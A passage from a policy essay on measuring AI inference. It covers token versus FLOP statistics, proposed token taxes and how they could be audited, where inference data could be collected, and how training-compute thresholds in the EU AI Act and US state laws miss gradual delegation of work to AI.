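The reply therefore holds for the amount of work AI does, but not for raw FLOP or tokens. Once a statistics office had converted the total into work, a low result would be more informative than a high one. If a country's inference could cover at most 2% of its work, even assuming the most efficient models available, AI can't be replacing most of its workers. A result of 200% might mean that AI is replacing workers en masse, or that much of the compute is used for video.

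### Which indicators would move first

In their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could do about 14% of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for about a tenth of those, so AI performed around 1.4% of all tasks.

| Scenario | Tasks AI performs in 2030 | Labour's share of income in 2030 | Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 59.4% | −0.5% |
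| Substantial | 12% | 56.1% | −3.9% |
| Extreme | 30% | 45.2% | −21.5% |

The amount of work AI does changes first and by far the most. In the modest scenario it nearly triples, while labour's share falls by only 0.6 percentage points from 60%, a drop that would be hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations. In the substantial scenario labour's share falls by 3.9 points, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

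An early indicator is useful only if it moves differently in different scenarios. Korinek and colleagues note that AI use has grown rapidly with fairly muted effects on the labour market, which they say could mean either that AI's economic effects will stay small or that a much bigger change is just beginning. The speed of growth might help distinguish the two. From mid-2026 to 2030, the share of tasks AI performs grows by about 35% a year in the modest scenario and 140% a year in the extreme one. But the token totals that Google and OpenAI published were growing fourfold to sevenfold a year, much faster than even the extreme scenario. Treating tokens as tasks would therefore lead someone to conclude that the extreme scenario had already begun.

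Employment data may offer an earlier warning than labour's share and a clearer one than tokens. The *Canaries Dashboard* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) uses payroll records to track employment each month by age and by how exposed an occupation is to AI, on the theory that some groups of workers feel the effects before others. When the lab launched its indicators in June, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators". Employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, so young people's employment could plausibly fall first. It could also fall because of high interest rates or a weak economy, and comparing occupations with high and low exposure only partly rules out those causes.

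Other projects cover more of society. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, set up to track gradual disempowerment, gathers measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single series can describe the shift to AI agents, and combines data on investment, adoption by companies, robot installations and data-centre electricity with labour-market projections. These measures all describe how much AI a society has or what happens to its workers. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes tracking how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much say people keep in them, which is closer to measuring human influence.

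People could lose political influence before economic indicators change. A government could automate its police and surveillance while nearly everyone still had a job. It would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders, yet labour's share of income would stay the same and the extra inference might be too small to notice in a national total. Tracking AI's role in security forces, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, could detect this if the government let outsiders investigate.

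## Who could collect inference statistics

Economists can track employment and labour's share of income because governments have collected the underlying records for decades. China's government publishes a total count of tokens, but the United States has no official record of inference. Several kinds of organisation each hold part of the information, and some would benefit from a figure that was too high or too low.

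### What each collector can see

| Collector | What it can record | What it can't see | What it could gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Tokens by product and customer, including free and internal use | Open-weight models that others run | Investors like high totals; a tax would reward low ones |
| Cloud providers | Chips rented and for how long; tokens for models they operate | Tokens on chips that customers operate themselves | Hiding idle chips, or shielding a big customer |
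| Chip makers | Chips sold, and the first buyer | Resold chips, and what any chip is running | Hiding sales that break export rules |
| Electricity suppliers | Power use at each site | Which servers use the power, and for what | Very little, since they bill by the meter |
| Statistical agencies | Whatever the law lets them ask | Anything companies don't record | Little, unless the government wants AI to look strong |
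| Tax authorities | Sales, and billed tokens if they tax them | Free and internal use | Little, but the companies they tax gain by under-reporting |

Model developers have the best records because they charge by the token. They know how many tokens were input, output or cached, and usually which country the bill went to. They also know about free use.

The data a cloud provider has depends on what it sells. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, it has to count tokens to bill for them. A provider that only rents out chips knows how long the customer had them and how much power they drew. A statistics office could avoid double counting by collecting token counts only from the company that operates the model, even if another company developed it.

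The idea of using cloud providers as go-betweens comes from earlier work on regulating AI through its hardware. *Position*, a proposal to tax inference by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), credits it to Heim and colleagues, who in 2024 described how compute providers could keep records, verify what AI companies report and enforce rules for a government. The largest providers already log how much compute each customer uses and whether it goes to training or inference. Korinek and McKelvey lacked this split between training and inference, so it may be the most useful figure a cloud provider could provide.

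The arrangement works best when the cloud provider and the developer are separate companies. Google develops models, designs chips and runs a cloud business, so comparing its token count with its cloud records would mean checking the company's figures against its own. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on such a combined company, but the check still wouldn't be independent.

Chip makers' and electricity suppliers' records measure tokens less directly, but an AI company would find them harder to influence. Korinek and McKelvey, for example, start from projections of data-centre electricity use, work out how many hours each type of chip must have run to use that much, and multiply by rental prices. They estimate 10.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, with a rental value of $219 billion.

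As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second, worldwide estimate from chip sales. In that estimate, spending grew 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% in the American one. They consider the methods consistent once they allow for the difference in geography, but the 2024 gap is large enough that one of the estimates could still be far off.

Electricity suppliers could improve on projections of data centres' power use by replacing them with meter readings. But the suppliers couldn't tell AI servers from ordinary ones in the same building, and they would miss power that a data centre generates for itself.

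### What business surveys leave out

The US Census Bureau gets most of its information on AI use from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, each reporting every 12 weeks for a year. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Over roughly the same period, the token total for Google's products grew about 2.5-fold, but the survey can't detect heavier use by businesses that already used AI.

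*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32% of employees. The second figure, which weights firms by size, is a better guide to how many people work somewhere that uses AI, but it doesn't show how many of those people use it, or for how much of their work.

Changes in question wording also break the series. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". A firm that used AI only to screen job applicants could reasonably have answered no in October and yes in December.

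American surveys used to ask roughly how much firms used AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, describe a 2019 survey that let firms choose between low, moderate and high use, and a 2022 survey that offered "a lot", "somewhat" and "a little". A 2023 survey asked only whether firms had used or tested AI. To compare the years, Highfill and Samuels had to reduce every answer to yes or no, counting testing as use. By their measure, AI use fell from 5.2% of companies in 2022 to 4.4% in 2023, but the 2023 figure comes from a different survey, which asked about the previous two weeks rather than the previous three years. In the 2022 data, almost a quarter of companies didn't know whether they used AI.

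The Census Bureau plans to measure AI spending next. Its *Content Changes Between the 2024 and 2025 AIES* lists a new question on "AI technologies expenses" for the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which companies in the sample must answer by law. In *Supporting Statement A*, the bureau describes this as its first attempt to measure AI spending quantitatively and says it expects about 305,000 respondents. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked for something similar in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, arguing that spending would show the depth of AI use, while adoption shows only its breadth.

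Collection of the 2025 data began on 30 March 2026, and the results are not due until May 2027, according to the Census Bureau's *Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES)*. If token use grows fourfold a year, the low end of the recent growth in Google's and OpenAI's totals, by then it will be about 14 times its mid-2025 level.

The survey also leaves out households, farms, businesses without employees and most of government, so it would miss a government agency that let a model decide cases. Companies that pay for office software with built-in AI will have to decide how much of the subscription counts as AI, and their accountants will surely do this differently. The Census Bureau is dropping its question on capital spending on software at the same time, which will make it harder to see whether AI spending is replacing spending on other software.

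### AI in the national accounts

When a law firm buys access to a model, national accountants treat the purchase as an input to legal services, so it adds nothing separately to GDP. They usually record it in the same category as the firm's other software. Highfill and Samuels, of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), write that the American accounts have no line item for AI. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026) explain in *AI and the rise of software investment* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity statistics capture AI only implicitly, through the software that businesses own.

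*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) argues that agencies should start by recording which AI services firms buy, using administrative records or transactions. The new international accounting standard makes AI a separate type of software, but agencies need data on purchases to fill in that category. The new Census question will give each company's total AI spending, which is less detail than Coyle and Poquiz want because it won't separate a chatbot subscription from an agent that processes insurance claims.

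They doubt that even complete purchase records would be enough. If statisticians had kept such tables during the industrial revolution, the tables would have shown rising purchases of steam engines and rising cotton output, but not that work had moved into factories. To see that, someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, a table might show hospitals buying more AI every year without showing when doctors delegated decisions to it by no longer checking its output.

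Free services are missing altogether. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from 2025 in which about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users paid for the standard subscription, or roughly 4%. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a BEA working paper, treat free content as barter. The user of a free chatbot gives the company attention or personal data and gets answers in return, and the accountant values those answers at what they cost to produce. Businesses use some free content as an input, so only the rest counts towards GDP:

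**addition to GDP = cost of producing free content − the part businesses use**

Including all free content, from television to web search to AI, would have raised real GDP growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. Nakamura and colleagues think AI is the likely reason for the increase. Their result depends heavily on how they adjust for falling prices. They estimate that the price of AI content fell 41% a year, based partly on how quickly AI training datasets have grown, an odd proxy for the price of an answer. Korinek and McKelvey use the prices developers pay for a given level of performance and estimate that the price of inference fell 94% a year. If spending stayed constant for two years, output would be about 2.9 times as high at the first rate and more than 250 times as high at the second.

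Nakamura and colleagues also have no direct data on how free AI use divides between work and leisure, so they use the split for other digital media, which comes largely from surveys of time spent online. Developers could estimate this split much better from their own logs, though they would still have to guess when somebody uses a personal account at work.

Korinek and McKelvey propose putting AI in a satellite account, a set of tables that statisticians publish alongside the main accounts without changing GDP. They want agencies to begin now because national accounting changes slowly. National accounts began counting research as investment decades after this was first proposed.

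### The token tax

Irwin and colleagues designed the most detailed collection scheme, though its purpose is to raise money. They fear that as AI replaces workers, governments will lose income tax revenue and with it their reason to care about citizens, much as in the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They propose charging AI companies a percentage of what they bill for tokens.

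The charge would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. AI companies with revenue below some threshold would also be exempt. The exemption for business use follows the standard advice that consumption taxes should not fall on inputs to production. It is hard to reconcile with the aim of a robot tax, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over employees. If a bank replaced its loan officers with a model, for example, the tokens it used would be an untaxed input.

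An AI company that wanted to pay less could under-report in several ways. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so the company could report the split with the fewest tokens. It could run a cheaper model than it claims, or leave out hidden reasoning that neither the customer nor the auditor can read. To deal with this, Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider audit the count in up to three stages.

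The provider first checks the reported token counts without access to the model's workings. It might compare them with its own usage logs, or estimate the amount of hidden reasoning from the questions and answers. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on two further tools. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that an auditor could use to confirm the model and the number of tokens. The other is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can certify what ran inside it without revealing the contents.

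If that fails, the company pays a standard rate. An independent commission would keep a table of the average number of tokens per request for each type of model, broken down by language. The auditor would then need to establish only which model the company ran. Norway taxes oil using standard values of this kind.

Companies can exploit standard rates when use varies a lot. Suppose the standard is 2,000 tokens per request, and a company whose customers run agents averages 20,000. If it reports 1,500, the auditor rejects the figure and charges it for 2,000, a tenth of what it owes. Companies with the heaviest use would gain the most from failing the first check, unless failing carried a penalty.

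In the last stage, third-party auditors would inspect the company from the inside, seeing how the model generates its output and counting the tokens directly. Irwin and colleagues want this only as a last resort, because companies regard the details as trade secrets and legislators would find it hard to require such access. But they acknowledge that the first two stages remain unsolved research problems, so any government that introduced the tax today would have to start with these audits.

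They also answer the objection that the tax would drive AI companies abroad or keep AI from getting cheap enough to spread, saying that governments could exempt small firms and delay the tax until AI is producing exceptional growth or profits. They expect the United States or China to resist, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and suggest that a group of countries act together. They respond to the objection that the system would be a bureaucratic nightmare by arguing that its cost would be small compared with the revenue governments stand to lose. They may be right, but they estimate neither amount.

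Nobody can say yet how much such a tax would raise. Korinek and McKelvey estimate American revenue from AI services at $164 billion in 2025, but they calculate this by multiplying the rental value of the chips used for inference by 1.5. The figure therefore includes free use, which involves no payment to tax. They also point out that a government needs to know the size of a tax base before it can plan around the revenue.

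### Tokens or FLOP?

Irwin and colleagues consider a FLOP tax the most serious alternative to a token tax and accept that it may be easier to audit. Their main argument for taxing tokens is an example in which a developer halves the computation a model needs to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website. The model still replaces the same amount of human work, but a FLOP tax would bring in half as much, while a token tax would bring in the same amount.

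This holds if the government charges a fixed sum per token. Under the proposed percentage charge, revenue would follow the price, so if competition halved the price along with the computation, the tax would halve too. Token counts are also less stable than the example suggests, since a new tokeniser or a longer chain of reasoning can change the count for the same job. On balance, tokens are still a closer measure of the work done than FLOP, and they can carry information that FLOP can't, such as which model wrote them and for what product.

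Operators who want to bill for inference across companies have run into the same problem. In *Token-as-a-Utility*, Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) note that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and that the resources needed to produce a token depend on how many people the chips are serving at that moment. By the figures Epoch AI used for Kimi K2.6, a token takes about 95 times as much of a rack's time when the rack serves one user as when it serves a hundred. Aun and colleagues prove that, as a result, no meter can simultaneously add up across requests, ignore who else is using the chips, and match the exact cost. Their proof compares serving a hundred identical requests together with serving them one at a time. A meter with the first two properties must give the same total in both cases, but the costs differ.

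A company settling a bill may care a great deal about the third property, but a statistics office doesn't need it. The office needs figures it can add together, and the national total shouldn't change just because operators have packed their chips more tightly.

Aun and colleagues propose a common unit, defined as the resources needed to generate one token with a particular small open-weight model under fixed conditions. Published coefficients would convert every other model's tokens into this unit. In their simulation of a service with several customers, counting all tokens equally mispriced customers' use by a factor of 7.36, and the common unit reduced this to 2.39. The unit would make companies' totals far easier to compare. But it measures resources, so when a model becomes more efficient and the coefficients are updated, the same work counts for less. Irwin and colleagues criticize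 FLOP for the same reason.

Collecting both tokens and chip-hours would cost little more than collecting one, and would show when the relationship between them changes.

### What a statistic can do without

A tax authority has to get each company's bill right, because an error costs somebody money and can end in court. A statistics office only needs a roughly accurate total, with errors that stay consistent from month to month. It can sample small companies, estimate missing answers and correct old figures later.

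A statistics office could use cloud records as a rough check on what the largest companies report. Suppose an operator reports 10 trillion tokens a day from a model that needs 80 billion FLOP per token, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the chips achieve between 5% and 30% of their peak, the work would occupy between about 16,000 and 94,000 H100-equivalents. If a cloud provider's records showed 200,000 chips running inference for this operator, the office would need an explanation. A record of 60,000 would be consistent with an honest report, but also with one that left out half of the tokens. That margin would be too wide for a tax authority, but a statistics office could accept it, particularly if companies had little reason to lie.

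Several features of the token tax would do active harm to a statistic:

- Exempting business use would remove much of the delegated work that the series is supposed to track.
- Standard rates would hide change. If agents pushed the true average from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens per request, a total based on the standard would stay flat until the commission updated its table.
- Waiting for exceptional growth would mean having no earlier figures to compare with. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law early, and nothing prevents reporting from starting years before the charge.

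Tax records also have weaknesses as a source of statistics. One reason the Census Bureau gives for not simply using tax returns is that the tax agency doesn't insist on the accuracy of every entry as long as taxable income and the tax paid are correct. For example, one company may include wages in the cost of goods sold while another leaves them out. A token tax could likewise produce carefully audited totals but unreliable breakdowns by industry or type of use, and a measure of delegation needs those breakdowns most.

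Separating the collection of inference statistics from tax collection would help keep companies honest. If companies believed the tax office would see their token reports, they would have a strong incentive to underreport. American law requires the Census Bureau to keep survey answers confidential.

The objections about innovation and foreign retaliation are much weaker without a charge. The administrative cost should also be modest. The entire Annual Integrated Economic Survey is expected to cost the government $31 million in fiscal year 2026, and a survey of companies that operate large models would have far fewer respondents.

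### Inference that nobody bills for

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines have no outside provider to count their tokens. Irwin and colleagues consider this a core problem, because a company could deliberately run models this way to avoid the tax. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, or chips that can certify how they are used. A statistics office could start more simply by asking large companies how many AI chips they own and how many tokens they process on them. Many could answer, because the software that runs a model can usually count tokens. Small companies would be easy to miss, but they are unlikely to own many advanced chips.

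Phones and laptops are harder to cover. If a billion phones each processed 10,000 tokens a day with a 3-billion-parameter model, they would process 10 trillion tokens a day in total, almost half the total for OpenAI's developer interface in April 2026. At 6 billion FLOP per token, Kimi K2.6 could process only 750 billion tokens with the same computation. Leaving out personal devices could therefore make a token total much too low while hardly affecting a FLOP total. Phone makers could estimate this use from a sample of customers who agree to share their counts, much as television companies have long estimated audiences from a panel of households.

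Developers' internal use matters more than its size suggests, because it includes AI's work on the next generation of AI. At Google, internal tools for programmers made up only about 3% of the broad count in May 2026. A tax at the point of sale would miss internal use because nothing is sold, and a survey of AI spending would mostly miss it because a developer doesn't buy its own model. Estimates from chips and electricity include it but can't separate it from other use. Korinek and McKelvey picture the AI economy as an island that exports its services, and AI tools used in AI research are not among those exports. Measuring this internal use would require the developers' own logs.

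Inference also crosses borders easily, so whoever collects the statistics has to decide which country to count it in. If a shipping firm in Athens uses an American model that runs in an Irish data centre, Irwin and colleagues would tax the tokens in Greece. This would give countries without AI companies some of the revenue, and would stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving data centres to places with lower rates. Statistics on delegation should also count the tokens in Greece, because that is where people have handed over the work.

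Bills don't always show where people use AI. If a multinational buys tokens for all its offices through a subsidiary in Dublin, usage by its staff in Greece will appear under Ireland. Operators could ask large customers for a breakdown by country, or estimate one from where requests originate.

A country could publish one total for its data centres and another for its residents. If its data centres processed 2 trillion tokens a day and its residents used 5 trillion, at least 3 trillion would have to come from abroad. Coyle and Poquiz note that governments want to know how far their AI systems depend on foreign suppliers, but current trade statistics aren't detailed enough to measure this.

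### Publishing totals without exposing anyone

A statistics office wouldn't need to read anyone's prompts. Aun and colleagues propose keeping a record of every request for billing disputes, including its token counts, the model and the conditions on the chips. A national statistic needs only monthly sums, which operators could calculate themselves and send without customers' names. Privacy would become a much bigger issue if the office also wanted to know what kind of decision each request concerned, because a person or a model would have to read the conversations.

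Trade secrets are harder to protect because so few companies account for most of the tokens. Suppose one operator processes 60 trillion tokens a day, a second processes 35 trillion, and all others together process 5 trillion. If the government publishes the total of 100 trillion, the second operator can subtract its own 35 trillion and learn that its rival processes at most 65 trillion, about 8% above the true figure. If there were only two operators, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

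Publishing an index would make this harder. If the office set January at 100 and reported 130 for June, the second operator would learn that the market had grown by 30 percent, but couldn't do the subtraction without knowing the total for some month. An index would still be enough to track a trend. Delaying the figures by a few months would also make them less useful to competitors, though somewhat less useful as a warning too. The totals may not be very secret anyway, since Google readily announces its own.

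The statistics could also reveal individual customers' usage. Google's largest cloud customers each process about a trillion tokens a day, so a single bank could easily account for most of the tokens in its industry and region. The office would have to merge the total for that industry and region with others or withhold it. Finer breakdowns reveal more about delegation, but they leave fewer customers in each category, which makes each customer's usage easier to infer.

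The conflict between confidentiality and publication is sharpest for government. A category such as "decisions on disability benefits" might contain only one agency, and the usual rules for protecting businesses would prevent publication of its figure. But a public agency has no competitors, and the people whose claims it decides have a strong interest in knowing how many claims a model handled. A law on inference statistics could reasonably keep companies' figures confidential and require public bodies to publish theirs.

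## How inference statistics differ from training-compute reporting

Several laws already require AI developers to account for computation, but only the computation used in training. The laws are meant to identify individual models that might be dangerous, so the reports contain very little about how much anyone uses AI. This limits their value as a model for inference statistics, even though they use FLOP and apply to some of the companies that inference statistics would cover.

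### How a developer counts training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's size and training data, or from the chips used. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip-based method multiplies the chips' combined speed by the time they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. About 53,000 of them would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

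Sources disagree somewhat about what to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. A recital of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the EU's total already includes some inference when its output is used to build a model.

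The choice of which training stages to count matters more now than it did in 2024. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training its model Grok 4. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Counting only pre-training would leave out about half of the total.

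Even so, a training-compute threshold doesn't need a very precise total. Heim and Koessler point out that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equals about six months of growth.

### The rules as of December 2026

Under European Commission guidelines for the AI Act, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer further duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and PPC Land reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

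California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
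| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; the fullest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Notify the government, share results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

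The EU dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Around 20 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and none were known to be above 10²⁶, according to Pistillo and Villalobos' *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so, though a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities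 for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### Laws that come close to requiring inference reports

None of these four rules requires a developer to report how many tokens its models process or how much computation they use once deployed. China may be an exception. Its government publishes a national token total but hasn't said whether companies must supply the figures.

Two EU laws measure use by counting users, which doesn't show how heavily those users use the service. Under the AI Act, reach is one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model, and the Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

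In 2024, Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, lists "scale of use" alongside compute and parameters as grounds for extra duties. The draft was an academic proposal, not a government bill.

Other rules concern hardware. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s. Such clusters can run inference as well as training, so these reports would have recorded some inference capacity. EU energy law requires operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their electricity use every year, but not what the chips are used for.

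### One model's total against a society's monthly flow

| | Training-compute reporting | Inference statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | FLOP used to train one model | Tokens or FLOP that all models use in a period |
| Timing | Known before release | Known only after the use has happened |
| Reporters | A few developers | Developers, cloud providers and companies that run models themselves |
| Proxy for | What one model can do | How much people use AI |
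| Consequence of a high figure | Duties for the developer | A reason to find out what changed |

Heim and Koessler favour training compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can require good security before there is a model to steal. Inference volume can be measured only once the model is in use, which may be too late. If a model can help someone build a weapon, its first few thousand tokens may be enough. The delay matters much less when the aim is to track a change that takes years.

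They also consider the number of users as a metric. They think it tracks the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse, but may be a poor measure of the risk from a misaligned or stolen model. They suggest combining it with training compute to identify the models with the most users. Inference volume has similar strengths and weaknesses, and also reflects how heavily each person uses AI.

A gap in coverage can matter more in a training-compute scheme, where a single missing developer may have the most dangerous model in the world, than in an inference survey, where leaving out a small operator hardly changes the national total. Training-compute reporting is also harder to avoid, because a developer that trains with less compute usually gets a weaker model, whereas an operator can reduce its token count just by changing its tokeniser.

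### How quickly use overtakes training

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, an estimate from Epoch AI that Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, uses. That is about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model activates 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so at two FLOP per parameter it needs about 1.02 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. The number of tokens at which serving the model has taken as much computation as training it is

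**4.94 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.02 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 484 trillion tokens**

The table shows how long this would take if gpt-oss-120b handled some of the daily totals from earlier sections.

| Tokens a day | Where the figure comes from | Time until serving equals training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | One of Google's largest cloud customers | 484 days |
| 22 trillion | OpenAI's developer interface, April 2026 | 22 days |
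| 107 trillion | All Google products, May 2026 | 4.5 days |
| 500 trillion | China, June 2026 | 23 hours |

At 22 trillion tokens a day, serving the model for a year would take about 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 times its training compute and eight times the EU's threshold. The threshold applies only to training compute, which would still be 4.94 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The inference estimate leaves out attention, which makes it too low, and counts cached input as newly processed, which makes it too high.

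For other models, pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and serving takes two, so serving uses more total compute than pre-training once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

Whole companies pass these numbers even faster. If half of OpenAI's chips were serving users at the end of 2025, and ran at 5 to 30% of their peak speed, those chips performed 10²⁵ FLOP every 5 to 32 hours.

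### Why training thresholds miss gradual change

A model's training compute stays the same however many people use it. Suppose a welfare ministry downloads gpt-oss-120b and uses it to summarise case files in the first year, draft letters in the second and decide claims in the third. The ministry hasn't trained a model, and OpenAI, which trained this one, may not know that the ministry is using it. If twenty other ministries do the same, no model's training compute rises and no developer has anything new to report.

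Much routine delegation may go to models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Checking whether a form is complete, for example, doesn't require the most capable model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. A regulator who tracked only models above that level could therefore miss most of the decisions people have delegated to AI, even with a thorough knowledge of the most advanced models.

Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute thresholds solve this problem. They write that discrimination in hiring, education and public services depends on how organisations use AI, and that rules to address it should also depend on the use. The AI Act has such rules for high-risk systems, but amendments in 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, most will apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028. The rules cover each system separately, so even full compliance wouldn't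 show how much decision-making had moved to AI overall.

### When extra inference makes a model more capable

Training thresholds are also an incomplete guide to what a model can do, because performance can depend on inference compute too. The thresholds are based on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more training compute. But OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, also scored higher on hard mathematics problems when it used more compute on each answer.

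Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference. The smaller model would be below every threshold in the table of rules, even though it performs like a model above them all. A company or a criminal with only a few important tasks could afford that much extra inference, though nobody could afford it for every request.

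Ord's position has softened somewhat. He first argued, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), that inference scaling could "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October 2025 he was writing that it complicates these thresholds but that regulators needn't abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models are still likely to be above the threshold.

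Heim and Koessler wrote before o1 appeared, but their paper contains a partial reply. They want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. Evaluators should then examine models above the threshold more closely, using whatever techniques bring out each model's full abilities. This works only for models above the threshold, so it misses the smaller model in Ord's example. Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual, yet OpenAI announced o1 four months after their paper first came out.

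Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on published benchmark results. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and beyond some point more tokens stopped helping. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He says that models trained with a tenth of the compute need roughly 25 times as much inference, but his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

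Both rates are close to Ord's assumption. Making up for a thousandfold difference in training would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference, compared with Ord's figure of 10,000. The disagreement is about whether a small model can keep improving with that much more inference. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus make this unlikely, but he also found that newer models can generally use more tokens before they reach one. He looked at single runs, not at the common method of generating many answers and keeping the best, and he had few results for each combination of training compute, token budget and release date. He wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement that depends on training thresholds. His conclusion suits the institute, though he also reports the evidence against it.

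A developer can also use inference during training by letting a model think for a long time, training a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. This computation counts towards the EU's training-compute threshold. But Ord notes that the threshold triggers oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a developer could make rapid progress internally without outsiders knowing. A separate figure for developers' internal inference might give some warning, because each round uses a great deal of inference.

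### Should inference count towards the threshold?

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that American and European regulators take inference compute into account. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can generally replace about 99% of a model's training compute.

The inference compute a model uses on one task is different from its aggregate inference compute. If 100 million people each ask a chatbot for a recipe, the total is large, but the chatbot is no more capable than before. If one laboratory uses 100,000 times the usual amount of compute on a single chemistry problem, it may get an answer the model couldn't otherwise have found, while adding almost nothing to a national total. Adding a model's total inference compute to its training compute would therefore single out popular models, whether or not they were dangerous.

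Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models whose developers have trained them to use long reasoning. He acknowledges that this would make the threshold less clear, and that clarity is its main virtue. Another option is to test what models can do with a large inference budget. Developers following the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already have to account for inference compute. California would have to amend SB 53 to replace its compute threshold with one based on capabilities, whereas the EU could use the AI Act as it stands.

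### Extending existing reports to inference

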